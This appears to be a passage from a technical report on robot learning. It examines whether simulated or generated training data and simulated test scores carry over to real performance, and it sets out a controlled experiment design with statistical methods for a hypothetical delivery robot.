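### Comparing generated images with retrieved ones

The benefit of training on a learned generator's output might come from the real images or videos used to train the generator, which developers could have used directly. As a control, Geng and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* to search the generator's training data for relevant real images, train on those, and compare the result with training on generated images.

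Suppose the delivery robot's developers retrain the detector on 10,000 generated images of pedestrians at dusk. As a control, they would retrain a second copy on 10,000 real images of pedestrians at dusk from the generator's training data. If the second copy does as well, the generator has added nothing beyond convenient access to its training data. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, the retrieved real images gave better results than the generated ones.

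They don't rule out that generated images could do better. A generator could be valuable for combinations that its training data lacks, such as a pedestrian in an unusual costume on an icy street. Generated images are also useful when developers can't get the original data, perhaps because it is private or the generator's owner won't release it.

The WorldUAV experiments lack this control. Developers without access to the world model's training videos could approximate it by searching the same stock-footage sites for real drones and labelling what they find. This would take more labour than using the generated images, which come with labels, and a fair comparison would have to account for the difference.

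The control doesn't apply directly to MolmoBot, because its physics simulator wasn't trained on recordings. The closest equivalent would be to spend the same money on real demonstrations. The researchers estimate that a simulated demonstration costs one or two cents in rented computing, so the same money would buy very few real ones.

### The case for real data

Many robot developers believe that simulation is not enough by itself. MolmoBot calls this the prevailing view, and several of the results above support it.

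The RoboSnap policies provide the best evidence. Training on 30 real demonstrations produced nearly twice the success rate of training on 4,000 simulated ones, even though the simulated demonstrations took place in a copy of the same room. A lack of variety can't easily explain this, because the simulated set was much more varied. The more likely causes are errors in the reconstruction, in the simulated contact between objects and in how the simulated arm moves. RoboSnap estimates friction and mass from a vision-language model's general knowledge, for instance, instead of measuring them.

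In the MolmoBot project, researchers trained one version to output the joint positions the arm should reach and another to output changes from the current position. The two did about equally well in simulation, but the first did much better on the real arm. The simulator evidently left out something about the arm's movements that matters for the second version, perhaps small errors that build up over time. Adding more simulated rooms wouldn't reveal such a problem.

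The training data in MolmoBot and RoboSnap covers only rigid objects and objects with hinges or slides. It includes no cloth, liquids or loose grains, so the results give no reason to expect that a robot trained on it could fold laundry or pour rice.

Hardware faults also interrupted five of the nine door-opening attempts with Ai2's mobile robot. Neither project tested how well a policy works as a gripper wears smooth or a joint loosens over months of use. Developers could simulate faults of this kind, but they would first have to learn from real robots what the faults look like.

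However, the policies trained on the most real data did poorly in some real rooms. π0.5 succeeded in only 3 of 30 attempts in the bedroom, where MolmoBot succeeded in 26. Real demonstrations capture contact and sensor errors correctly, but only for the arrangements people recorded. The MolmoBot researchers still expect that reliable robots may need real data from the place where they will work, including the robots' own failures and people's corrections, with simulation supplying the interactions that are easy to simulate.

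## Whether simulated test scores predict real performance

Most of the gains reported for robot arms and driving systems were measured in simulation, because real trials need hardware, time and people to reset the scene. A simulated score is evidence about real performance only if simulated and real results tend to agree. To check this, researchers run the same policies on matching simulated and real tasks and compare the success rates.

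### Two measures of agreement

The usual measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. If policy i succeeds at a rate of x_i in reality and y_i in simulation, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies, then

r = Σ (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ (x_i − x̄)² × Σ (y_i − ȳ)²].

A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relation.

Researchers often add a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which penalizes wrong rankings. For each policy, they look for other policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest real gap among those pairs. The MMRV is the average of these gaps:

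MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |x_i − x_j| × [1 if the simulator reverses the pair, otherwise 0].

Suppose the delivery robot's developers test four policies on the street and in two simulators. The table gives invented success rates.

| Policy | Street | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 35% |
| B | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| D | 40% | 35% | 60% |

The street scores differ from their average by 20, 10, −10 and −20 points, and the scores in simulator 1 differ from theirs by 10, 15, −10 and −15. The correlation is therefore 750 / √(1,000 × 650), or about 0.93. Simulator 1 makes one ranking error, placing B above A. Their street scores differ by 10 points, and this gap counts once for each policy, so the MMRV is (10 + 10 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 5 points, or 0.05. Simulator 2 ranks the best policy last. Its correlation is −0.31 and its MMRV is 0.30.

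A simulator can do well on both measures even if its success rates are wrong. The rates in simulator 1 are 10 points too low on average, so the developers couldn't use them to estimate how often the robot will fail. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee the right choice between two similar policies, since B still scores higher than A in simulator 1. A retrained robot and its baseline may well be as close in performance as A and B.

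### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed judging simulators by how closely simulated scores correlate with real ones, instead of by how realistic the simulators look. They made a 3D scan of a lab containing obstacles and imported it into Habitat, an indoor navigation simulator. They then tested nine models, trained in simulation, on steering a robot to given points in both the real lab and its simulated copy. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

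With Habitat set up as it was for a 2019 public competition, the correlation between success in the simulator and success in the lab was only 0.18. The correlation was 0.603 for a second score that also rewards short routes, but 9 of the 36 pairs of models ranked by that score changed order between the simulator and the lab.

The main cause was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall could slide along it, while the real robot stopped. Some models learned to use the sliding to cut corners through space that a robot can't pass through, and some of their routes were shorter than the shortest possible real one.

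A few changes to the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the second score, and cut the number of reversed pairs from 9 to 5. Kadian and colleagues attribute the original disagreement largely to sliding, but they changed several settings, so the change to sliding may not account for the whole improvement. They also searched for the settings that gave the highest correlation, so the agreement may be weaker for other models or in another building.

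### Current simulators for robot arms

The agreement between simulated and real scores still varies a lot between simulators. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five vision-language-action models, including π0 and π0.5, on a real arm and in three simulators. It varies the scene's appearance, the objects' positions, the wording of the instruction and the objects the arm has to handle. The correlation, averaged over these kinds of change, was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM.

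The averages hide large differences between kinds of change. In VLA-Arena, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.99 for reworded instructions but 0.24 for visual changes. The model that performed best under visual changes on the real arm ranked fourth of five in simulation. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because the researchers ran only five real trials for each combination of model, task and kind of change.

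For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team built a learned simulator by fine-tuning the Veo 2 video model on robot data to predict what four cameras will see as a two-armed robot moves. The team tested eight versions of a policy that had learned from people operating real robots, and compared their success rates in the simulator with their success rates on real arms across 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged success in the simulator by watching the generated videos, each eight seconds long. The simulated success rates were lower than the real ones, but the two were strongly correlated and the simulator ranked the policies accurately.

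The team also tested the simulator on unfamiliar scenes. An image editor added a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy or a new object for the robot to handle. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props and ran the robots in them. For the best policy, the simulated and real success rates under the four kinds of change had a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. But with only four points, unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time.

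Comparing five policies within each kind of change gives more evidence that simulated scores predict real performance. The simulated scores followed the real ones closely for cloths and toys. With new objects, all five policies did badly on the real robots, so there was little difference between them to predict.

### Judging policies that trained in the simulator

Zhang and colleagues used RoboSnap's reconstructed rooms both to generate simulated training data for a robot arm and to test policies. For the test, they fine-tuned π0.5 for ten tasks using only real demonstrations, then compared its success rate on each task in the real room and in the simulated copy. The correlation was 0.887 and the MMRV was 0.0066. For π0, the correlation was 0.849 and the MMRV was 0.05.

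Each correlation is calculated across ten tasks, so a high value shows that tasks that are hard in reality are also hard in the simulator. It doesn't show that simulator scores predict which of two policies is better at the same task. Other studies mix differences in difficulty with differences between policies. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, but its points combine four policies with several levels of difficulty, so some of the agreement may come from the harder levels being harder for every policy.

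How the policies were trained matters even more. The RoboSnap policies in this comparison had learned the tasks only from real demonstrations, so they had no chance to adapt to the simulator's errors. A policy trained on thousands of simulated demonstrations may have learned to rely on the way the simulator draws a spoon or lets a gripper hold it. Its simulated score could then rise much more than its real one. A simple model shows why the correlation can't rule this out:

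y = a + bx + kt.

Here x is a policy's real success rate, y is its simulated success rate, and t is the amount of training it has had in this simulator. The constant k is how much each unit of that training raises the simulated score without raising the real one. If no policy has trained in the simulator, t is always zero, so the correlation tests only the relation between y and x and can't be used to estimate k. But when developers compare a retrained robot with its baseline, only the retrained robot's simulated score includes the extra kt.

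In the delivery-robot example, suppose the developers train a fifth policy, E, in simulator 1, and it succeeds on 75% of trips there but 45% on the street. Adding E to the comparison lowers the correlation from 0.93 to 0.39 and raises the MMRV from 0.05 to 0.20. Developers who trusted the original correlation would choose E, which does 35 percentage points worse on the street than A.

This has happened in practice. Kadian's navigation models were trained in simulation, and some learned to exploit the simulator's errors. Two versions of MolmoBot's policy also performed very differently on the real arm, but simulated tests did not show this large difference. In RoboSnap's real rooms, policies trained only on simulated data did worse than those trained on real data. Zhang and colleagues report simulated scores only for the policies trained on real data, so it is unclear whether the reconstructed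 scenes would give the same ranking.

The same limitation applies to *X2Real* (2026), which takes a policy trained without simulated data and tests it in a simulated copy of a real scene. The correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.96 for general handling tasks, but 0.74 with precision tasks included. In the general tasks, the policy could often recover by trying again, so small simulation errors mattered less.

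Training models on simulator data doesn't always make the simulator's scores less predictive of real performance. In the comparison of three simulators, the researchers gave all five models a little extra training on data from REALM, and the average correlation rose from 0.79 to 0.88. This is probably because unfamiliar rendering had hurt some models more than others, and the extra training reduced this problem. Every model also received the same extra training, and if the artificial bonus kt is the same for every policy, it affects neither the correlation nor the MMRV. The researchers warn that too much fine-tuning can fit a model to fixed movements and hide how well it handles change.

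The correlation of 0.887 supports using RoboSnap to predict which tasks will be hard for a policy trained on real data. To show that it can also judge policies trained on its own scenes, researchers would need to include such policies in the comparison.

### RoboWorld and the missing mine

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) report an even higher correlation in *RoboWorld*. They tested eight publicly available policies in a video world model trained on DROID, the collection of real robot demonstrations. Each simulated run began with the first image of a real run from RoboArena, a large benchmark of policies on real arms. GPT-4o, a language model that can also interpret images, graded the 4,186 generated videos from 0 to 5. The policies' scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard.

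Part of this agreement depends on giving credit for partial progress. When the researchers counted only complete successes, the correlation was 0.901. In a check of roughly 100 videos, GPT-4o also gave scores about one point higher than people did, and it sometimes reported success when almost nothing in the scene had changed. If it overscores every policy by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but the scores overstate how well the robots perform.

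Jeon and colleagues also used an image editor to move the starting scenes to eight extreme settings, including a mine tunnel, a spacecraft and a nuclear facility. The policies' scores in these settings correlated with their RoboArena results at 0.970. They take this as a sign that RoboWorld could reliably evaluate policies before robots are deployed in such places.

They compared the scores from the extreme settings with the same leaderboard as before, which came from runs in ordinary settings, so that conclusion doesn't follow. No robot was tested in a real mine tunnel or spacecraft. The correlation shows that changing the starting image hardly affected how the policies ranked in the world model. It isn't evidence of how they would rank in the real places, or how often they would succeed there.

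A more accurate simulation could even have a lower correlation with the ordinary leaderboard. Suppose the best policy in ordinary rooms can't see objects through the dust in a real mine and does worst there. An accurate simulation of the mine would rank that policy last, which would lower the correlation. A simulation that left out the effects of dust would keep the correlation high. The Gemini Robotics Team avoided this problem by physically recreating its edited scenes, although cloths and toys on a table are much easier to arrange than a mine.

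### Choosing between drone detectors

Simulated tests can also mislead developers who are choosing a perception model. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) compared how detection systems scored on real and generated drone images in two cases, with four systems in each. In the first, the systems looked for debris on roads. The researchers made the synthetic images by editing real drone footage with an image generator, and scored the systems by F1, which combines precision and recall. The second case used detectors trained on VisDrone, a public set of drone photographs, and scored them by average precision. The table gives all scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

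| Case | System | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road debris | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.2 | 66.7 |
| | Qwen3-VL | 54.2 | 44.3 |
| | LocateAnything | 51.8 | 39.5 |
| | Rex-Omni | 46.7 | 26.2 |
| VisDrone classes | Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| | RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 |
| | YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 |
| | YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 |

For road debris, the synthetic test gives lower scores than the real test but the same ranking. The correlation, calculated from these scores, is about 0.98, and the MMRV is zero. Much of this agreement comes from Gemini's large lead. When Zhi and colleagues resampled the images to estimate uncertainty, only the three pairs that included Gemini had a clear order on both tests. The real set has only 76 images, so the ranking of the other three systems is uncertain.

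In the second case, the best detector on real images comes last on synthetic ones, and three of the six pairs change order. The correlation is about −0.46, but the MMRV is only 0.018 because the real scores are all within 2.2 points of each other. A developer who chose RF-DETR because of the synthetic test would score only 1.3 points lower on real images than with Faster R-CNN.

A low MMRV therefore doesn't mean that an improvement on the synthetic test will carry over to real images. Replacing Faster R-CNN with RF-DETR raised the score on synthetic images by almost 13 points but slightly lowered the score on real images.

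This reversal is weaker evidence against synthetic images than it seems. The real photographs come from VisDrone, while the synthetic images show scenes such as fires, illegal fishing and water rescues, so the detectors may rank differently because the subjects differ. All four detectors had also trained on VisDrone, so the real test was closer to their training data. Zhi and colleagues didn't estimate the uncertainty here either, and the small differences between the real scores could be due to chance.

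They also compared the synthetic images with real ones of the same kinds of scene. In the synthetic water-rescue images, only 0.35% of the labelled objects were as small as the smallest quarter of objects in the real ones. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real illegal-parking images and in none of the synthetic ones. The researchers don't claim these differences caused the reversal. But a detector that misses small, distant swimmers could still do well on the synthetic images, because they contain so few small objects.

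## An experiment that separates the two gains

To find out how simulated dusk scenes affect the delivery robot, its developers need several retrained versions and several tests. They can compare the versions to see what caused a gain, and compare the tests to see how far it extends. Most of the necessary controls appear in at least one of the studies above, but none combines them all.

### Five training arms

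A training arm is a group of robots that receive the same kind of data. Every arm starts from the same baseline network, mixes in the same share of old data and trains for the same number of steps. Each arm with new data gets 2,000 new scenes. In the simulated arms, a scripted driver that knows the exact position of every object supplies the correct actions, so no arm learns from a better teacher than the others.

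| Arm | New data | Alternative explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None; the original data again, with a new random seed | Extra training, luck, or a test made of the baseline's own failures |
| Random | Scenes from a fixed distribution in the same simulator | Any additional simulated data would have helped as much |
| Targeted | Scenes from a search for the baseline's failures | (the method under test) |
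| Second search | Failures found by a different kind of search | The gain depends on the habits of one generator |
| Real | Recordings of real streets at dusk | A modest amount of real data would have done better |

The random arm has to draw from the same ranges as the search. If the search can lower the sun to the horizon but the random generator stops at 10 degrees above it, the targeted arm may do better only because its training data includes a lower sun. The random arm must also keep its easy scenes, since discarding them would turn it into another search for failures.

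If the developers have only 300 real recordings, they can train one more version on 300 targeted scenes and compare it with the version trained on the recordings, which keeps the training sets the same size.

Collecting equal amounts of data can take unequal amounts of simulation, because a search runs many simulations before it finds 2,000 useful scenes. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) searched for obstacle layouts that bring a drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. A small neural network predicted the clearance for each layout, and they ran only the promising layouts in the full simulator. Of 900 simulated flights, 375 were near-collisions (42%), compared with 265 of 2,716 flights (about 10%) for random layouts.

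However, the 2,716 random flights also supplied the network's training data. If they count as part of the search, the total is 640 near-collisions in 3,616 flights, or 18%. Developers get more out of those training flights each time they reuse the network.

The delivery robot's developers should therefore compare the random and targeted arms twice. The first comparison gives both arms the same number of scenes, to test whether a targeted scene helps the robot more than a random one. Finding targeted scenes takes extra simulated runs, so the second comparison gives both arms the same number of runs, to test whether the search helps more than using those runs for additional random scenes.

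### What the control arm can reveal

A study of simulated walking robots shows how much these comparisons can change how we interpret a gain. In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) imitated motor faults by scaling each joint's commands up or down by as much as 30% or 50%. They fine-tuned robots for a million steps without faults, with random faults, or with damaging faults found by a search. They trained each version five times and generated new faults for the tests. In the table, a robot that moves at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

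| Robot | Faults in the test | Before | Trained without faults | Trained on random faults | Trained on searched faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Random | 62.9 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 89.3 |
| | Searched | 13.7 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 75.0 | 73.4 | 82.7 | 73.8 |
| | Searched | 12.1 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Ant | Random | 86.6 | 103.4 | 104.6 | 99.6 |
| | Searched | −21.0 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

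Training with searched faults improved HalfCheetah by 43 points on the searched test, and training without any faults improved it by 29. Without the fault-free version, all 43 points would seem to come from the searched faults. Fault-free training produced nearly half of the gain for Ant and almost none of it for Hopper, and a developer couldn't have guessed these shares in advance.

Compared with the fault-free version, training on random faults raised scores on searched faults by 41 points for Hopper, 11 for HalfCheetah and 23 for Ant. Training on searched faults raised Hopper's score on random faults by 11 points, left HalfCheetah's unchanged and lowered Ant's by 4. Ayabe and colleagues take Hopper's score of 89.3 as a sign that training on searched faults doesn't make a robot too specialized, but the other two robots didn't improve on random faults. The own-generator advantage between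 the two kinds of fault is 16 points for Hopper, 6 for HalfCheetah and 20 for Ant.

### Five tests

The developers run every arm on five tests, each further from the targeted training data than the one before:

- **The original test**, made of ordinary trips, shows whether the robot has lost earlier abilities.
- **Held-out families** come from the same search as the targeted data, but from different situations.
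- **Scenes from the second search** show whether the gain depends on one generator, and allow the developers to calculate the own-generator advantage.
- **A second simulator** with a different renderer and physics engine shows whether the robot has adapted to the first simulator.
- **Real trials** show whether it has adapted to errors that both simulators share.

A family is a group of scenes based on one situation, such as a person in a dark coat stepping out at a particular corner. The developers put each family entirely in either the training set or the test set. They also reserve some streets for testing, so the robot can't succeed by recognizing a background.

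The drone study by Shrinah and colleagues shows that a split by sample can miss large errors on new routes. On held-out random layouts for the flight route it had trained on, their network misjudged the clearance by 0.50 metres (root mean square error). On three other routes, the error was 0.71, 1.35 and 1.46 metres, although the program had rotated and shifted each route to line up with the original. The error was smallest on the route that, like the training route, crosses the obstacle area only once. The other two cross it two or three times, so the drone can meet the same obstacles again. Part of the increase may come from how the program chose the layouts on these three routes. It picked them for their low predicted clearance, which favoured cases where the network guessed too low. Either way, an error of 1.46 metres is nearly as large as the 1.5-metre limit that defines a near-collision.

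### Inside and outside the training range

Within each simulator, the developers should also test separately inside the range of the training data (interpolation) and beyond it (extrapolation). Packer and colleagues did this with default, random and extreme versions of each task. For one simulated runner, the default friction was 0.8, the random range was 0.5 to 1.1, and the extreme range covered the bands on either side, 0.2 to 0.5 and 1.1 to 1.4. They ran all nine combinations of training version and test version.

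Their interpolation score is the success rate after training and testing on the random range. Their extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates: default training with random tests, default training with extreme tests, and random training with extreme tests. Across six tasks, the PPO algorithm averaged 78.2% under default physics, 70.6% on interpolation and 48.4% on extrapolation.

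The delivery robot's developers could train with the sun 2 to 10 degrees above the horizon, then test both within that range and outside it, at 0 to 2 and 10 to 14 degrees. They should report the results separately, because one bad result lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. Success rates of 80%, 40% and 10% have an ordinary average of 43% but a geometric mean of 32%. Packer and colleagues also moved every parameter out of range at once in their extreme tests, so a poor score doesn't identify the parameter responsible.

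Their study also includes an early comparison of random and targeted training. The targeted method, EPOpt, runs the agent in many random environments but, after an initial phase, trains it only on the worst tenth of the runs. Adding EPOpt to PPO raised interpolation from 70.6% to 85.2% and extrapolation from 48.4% to 59.3%, although it did worse than plain PPO on three of the six tasks. Adding it to another standard algorithm, A2C, reduced interpolation from 76.6% to 7.7%, because the agents mostly failed to learn. Results for one learning algorithm may therefore not apply to another, and developers who want a general conclusion about targeting should repeat the main arms with a second model.

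### Leaving out one factor at a time

To find out whether the robot has learned something general about poor visibility, the developers train extra versions of the targeted arm. In each version, the training scenes hold one of the six environment parameters at its normal value, and extra scenes that vary the other five keep the total at 2,000. The developers then test each version on scenes that vary the parameter that was held fixed.

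Suppose the control robot fails on 40% of scenes with a tilted camera, the full targeted version on 20%, and the version that never trained with a tilted camera on 34%. Of the 20-point gain, 6 points came from training on other simulated changes, which is a coverage gain, and the other 14 required practice with tilted cameras. That practice may be valuable, but it gives little reason to expect robustness to a change that nobody thought to simulate.

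This part of the study takes 30 extra training runs, five for each of the six parameters. If that is too many, the best parameters to choose are the ones that seem least related to each other. A low sun and dark clothing, for example, both make a pedestrian hard to see, so training on one may provide a lot of practice for the other, as training on shifted images did for motion blur.

### Plotting gain against distance

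A distance plot doesn't require the developers to separate one factor from another. For each test scene e, the developers calculate the distance to the nearest scene a in the arm's training data:

d(e) = min over a of √[Σ ((e_k − a_k) / s_k)²].

Here e_k and a_k are the values of parameter k in the two scenes, and s_k is that parameter's standard deviation in the random arm. A distance of 1 could mean that the sun is one standard deviation higher and everything else is the same. The developers then group the test scenes by distance and plot the gain over the control arm for each group.

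Invented results for two retrained robots show what the plot adds:

| Distance to nearest training scene | Share of test scenes | Gain of robot 1 | Gain of robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 80% | 30 points | 24 points |
| 0.5 to 1 | 10% | 12 points | 21 points |
| 1 to 2 | 10% | 2 points | 17 points |
| Over 2 | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Robot 1 has the higher average gain, 25.4 points against 23.0, because most of the test scenes are close to the training data. But robot 2 keeps most of its gain on scenes further from the training data, so it is the better choice for unfamiliar streets. Poh and colleagues compared driving scenes that had been passed in the training data with scenes that hadn't, which is a simple version of this plot with only two groups.

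Distant scenes may also be easier or harder than nearby ones. If the control robot fails on only 5% of distant scenes, no robot can gain more than 5 percentage points there. The developers should also plot the share of the control robot's failures that retraining removed. To include conditions that the six parameters leave out, such as rain, they can make a second plot using the distance between images. They can measure that distance with the internal features of a network not used in the study, as Mintun and colleagues did for altered photographs.

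### Searching for failures again

After retraining, the developers repeat the search for failures from scratch, separately for each arm of the experiment, with the same number of simulated runs as the original search.

Retesting only the old failures favours any robot whose weaknesses differ from the baseline's, and it can't reveal new ones. Suppose the original search used 3,200 runs and found 400 scenes where the baseline robot failed. The retrained robot passes 380 of them (95%), but a new search finds 390 failures. Most involve pedestrians in pale coats in front of a low sun, a weakness the baseline didn't have.

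The new search has to include the control arm because search results vary by chance, and a robot trained with a new random seed will fail somewhat differently. Running several searches per arm from different starting points shows how large that variation is. The developers should also use both kinds of search on every arm, since training on one search's results may teach the robot to handle only the scenes that search tends to reach.

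Each reported failure needs a few more runs to confirm it. In one test by Shrinah and colleagues, the program submitted 60 layouts as near-collisions, but 7 of them no longer counted as near-collisions when the results were averaged over three new flights.

A search can find hundreds of variations on one remaining weakness, so the developers should count families of failures as well as individual scenes, grouping them by what the robot did, such as braking too late or steering into the road. Scenes that look different can produce much the same behaviour. The drone study had the most varied obstacle layouts of the four entries in its 2026 comparison but ranked third or fourth for variety of flight paths. Testing the robot on another 2,000 scenes, drawn at random rather than found by search, would show how common the remaining failures are in the simulator.

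Dreossi and colleagues came close to this test with their repeated searches, but they included no control or random arm, so their results can't show that targeting caused the car detector's improvement.

### Training runs and paired tests

Neural networks trained on identical data can differ noticeably, so the developers train a network five times for each arm of the experiment, using different random seeds. They also repeat the search for each training run, because its results may vary by chance.

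More test scenes can't replace more training runs. If success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two experimental arms with five runs each has a standard error of √(2 × 4² / 5), or 2.5 points, even with unlimited test scenes. With one run each, it is 5.7 points. In the study of walking robots, the published standard errors come from 500 test episodes pooled over five training runs, so they may understate the variation between runs.

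In simulation, every arm should face exactly the same scenes. The developers can then ignore the scenes in which two robots do equally well and count only those in which one succeeds and the other fails. If b is the number that only the retrained robot passes, c the number that only the control passes and n the total, the gain is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

Suppose we test the retrained robot and the control on the same 400 scenes. Both pass in 300 scenes, both fail in 30, only the retrained robot passes in 50, and only the control passes in 20. The retrained robot's pass rate is 7.5 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 2.1 points. Testing each robot on a separate set of 400 scenes would give a standard error of 2.6 points, so using the same scenes for both gives the same precision with over a third fewer test runs.

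### How many real trials

Real tests need more trials than most laboratories run. For a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the number of trials per arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates.

| True success rates | Trials needed per arm |
|---|---|
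| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 |
| 80% and 90% | 197 |
| 80% and 85% | 903 |

With 20 trials per arm and success rates near 50%, the difference between two arms has a standard error of √(0.25/20 + 0.25/20), or about 16 percentage points. A measured gain of 20 points could easily be due to chance.

Comparing the targeted arm with each of the four others creates four chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate by four, but each arm then needs about 280 trials instead of about 200 to distinguish 80% from 90%. The developers can avoid some of these extra trials by testing only the control, random and targeted arms on the street. They can answer the main questions with two comparisons, targeted against control and targeted against random.

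### Stopping early without fooling oneself

If developers check the results at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as an ordinary test shows a significant difference, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14%. Adding trials after an inconclusive result also raises it.

Sequential tests allow repeated checks as results come in. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed one called STEP, for trials that end in success or failure, in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* Its users choose the maximum number of trials and the false-alarm rate in advance. STEP then calculates whether to stop or continue for every possible pair of success counts, spreading the allowed risk of a false alarm evenly over the trials.

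On a real towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the other in 92%. STEP would have reached a decision after 19 to 23 trials of each policy, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. In another task, picking up a carrot, a policy succeeded in 59% of trials when distracting objects appeared more often and 68% when they appeared less often. After 100 trials in each condition, STEP's result was still inconclusive. Snyder and colleagues estimate that confirming a difference of that size would require allowing for about 500 trials per condition. They warn that an inconclusive result doesn't show that two policies are equally good.

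Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to partial credit with a test called N-SCORE. The delivery robot might score 1 for stopping in time, 0.5 for stopping too close to the pedestrian and 0 for a collision. After each pair of trials, N-SCORE updates a number X that starts at 1:

new X = old X × [1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)].

Here r_new and r_old are the scores of the retrained and control robots, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend only on earlier trials. If the retrained robot is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developers can therefore stop and declare an improvement when X reaches 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight clear wins in a row would be enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26.

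On existing robot data, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than ordinary fixed-size tests. But with partial credit, a robot could earn a better average score by stopping at a safer distance from most pedestrians while colliding just as often, so the developers still have to report collisions separately.

Simulated trials might also reduce the number of real trials needed. Snyder and colleagues mention recent methods that combine a few real trials with many simulated ones, but say these don't address comparisons between policies. Comparing arms this way is difficult because training in a simulator can raise a policy's simulated score more than its real one. A correction estimated for the control arm may therefore be wrong for the targeted arm, so each arm needs its own real trials.

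### Running the trials on the street

The street trials use a mannequin that a motor pulls across the pavement, so nobody is at risk. If a trial takes three minutes and the right light lasts half an hour, the developers can run ten trials per evening. Three arms with 200 trials each would take 60 evenings, which makes early stopping attractive.

Over 60 evenings, the weather, the street and the robot itself will change, and such changes can badly distort a comparison. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials but, after the laboratory was reorganized, failed all eight trials from the same starting positions. If its true success rate had still been 65%, the probability of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. Anyone who had tested an old policy before the reorganization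 and a new one afterwards would have attributed the drop to the new policy.

Their recommendations suit the dusk trials well:

- Run the arms in alternation during the same session, and don't tell the evaluator which one is driving.
- Match the starting conditions with marks on the ground or by overlaying a reference image on the camera's view.
- Write down the exact definition of success beforehand, and have someone else judge the trials.
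- Publish the number of trials, not just percentages, along with the kinds of failure.

A vague definition of success can affect the result even when everyone is honest. Three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the trial a failure and one called it a success. A more precise definition for the delivery robot could be reaching the far corner within two minutes while staying at least a metre from the mannequin.

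Starting conditions can matter more than the policy. In a shirt-folding task, Kress-Gazit and colleagues found overall success rates of 72% and 80% for two policies, but both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from another. Testing one policy mainly from easy positions and the other mainly from hard ones could have produced a large false difference. The delivery robot's trials should therefore come in groups of three, one per arm in random order, with the same coat, mannequin speed and starting point within each group. The trials should rotate through all five training runs of each arm, so that the result doesn't depend on one network that happened to train well.

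### What different results would mean

The pattern across arms and tests is more informative than any single score.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The control arm improves as much as the targeted arm | Extra training, or the choice of test scenes, produced the gain |
| The random and targeted arms improve equally | Simulated data helps, but the search adds nothing |
| The targeted arm leads only on scenes from its own search | The gain is mostly fit to that generator |
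| It leads on both searches but not in the second simulator | Coverage improved within the first simulator, and the robot may also depend on that simulator's quirks |
| It leads in both simulators but not on the street | The simulators share an error, or there were too few real trials |
| It passes old failures, but a new search finds as many as in the control arm | Retraining replaced old weaknesses with new ones |
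| It leads on hard scenes but does worse on ordinary trips | The value of the retraining depends on how common hard scenes are |
| It leads on every test, and new searches find fewer kinds of failure | Targeting produced a coverage gain |

The results are likely to be mixed. The targeted arm might lead by 30 points on its own search, 15 on the second search and 5 on the street. All three figures could be correct, but only the street result directly measures the improvement in actual use. It could take hundreds of trials to tell whether a 5-point lead there is real or due to chance.

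### Controls in the published studies

Each of the main studies above used some of these controls. The last column lists, for each study, a missing control that would make its result much easier to interpret.

| Study | Useful controls | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| Car detector (Dreossi and colleagues) | Four samplers tested on one another's failures; repeated searches | An equal number of extra random images |
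| Car detector (*Scenic*) | Fixed number of training images; tests from general programs | Retrained detectors tested by weather and time of day |
| TaxiNet | Random and targeted images in equal numbers; equal training | Repeated training runs; another runway |
| Perturbed driving images (Lambertenghi and colleagues) | Tests in rendered weather | The same new roads without perturbations |
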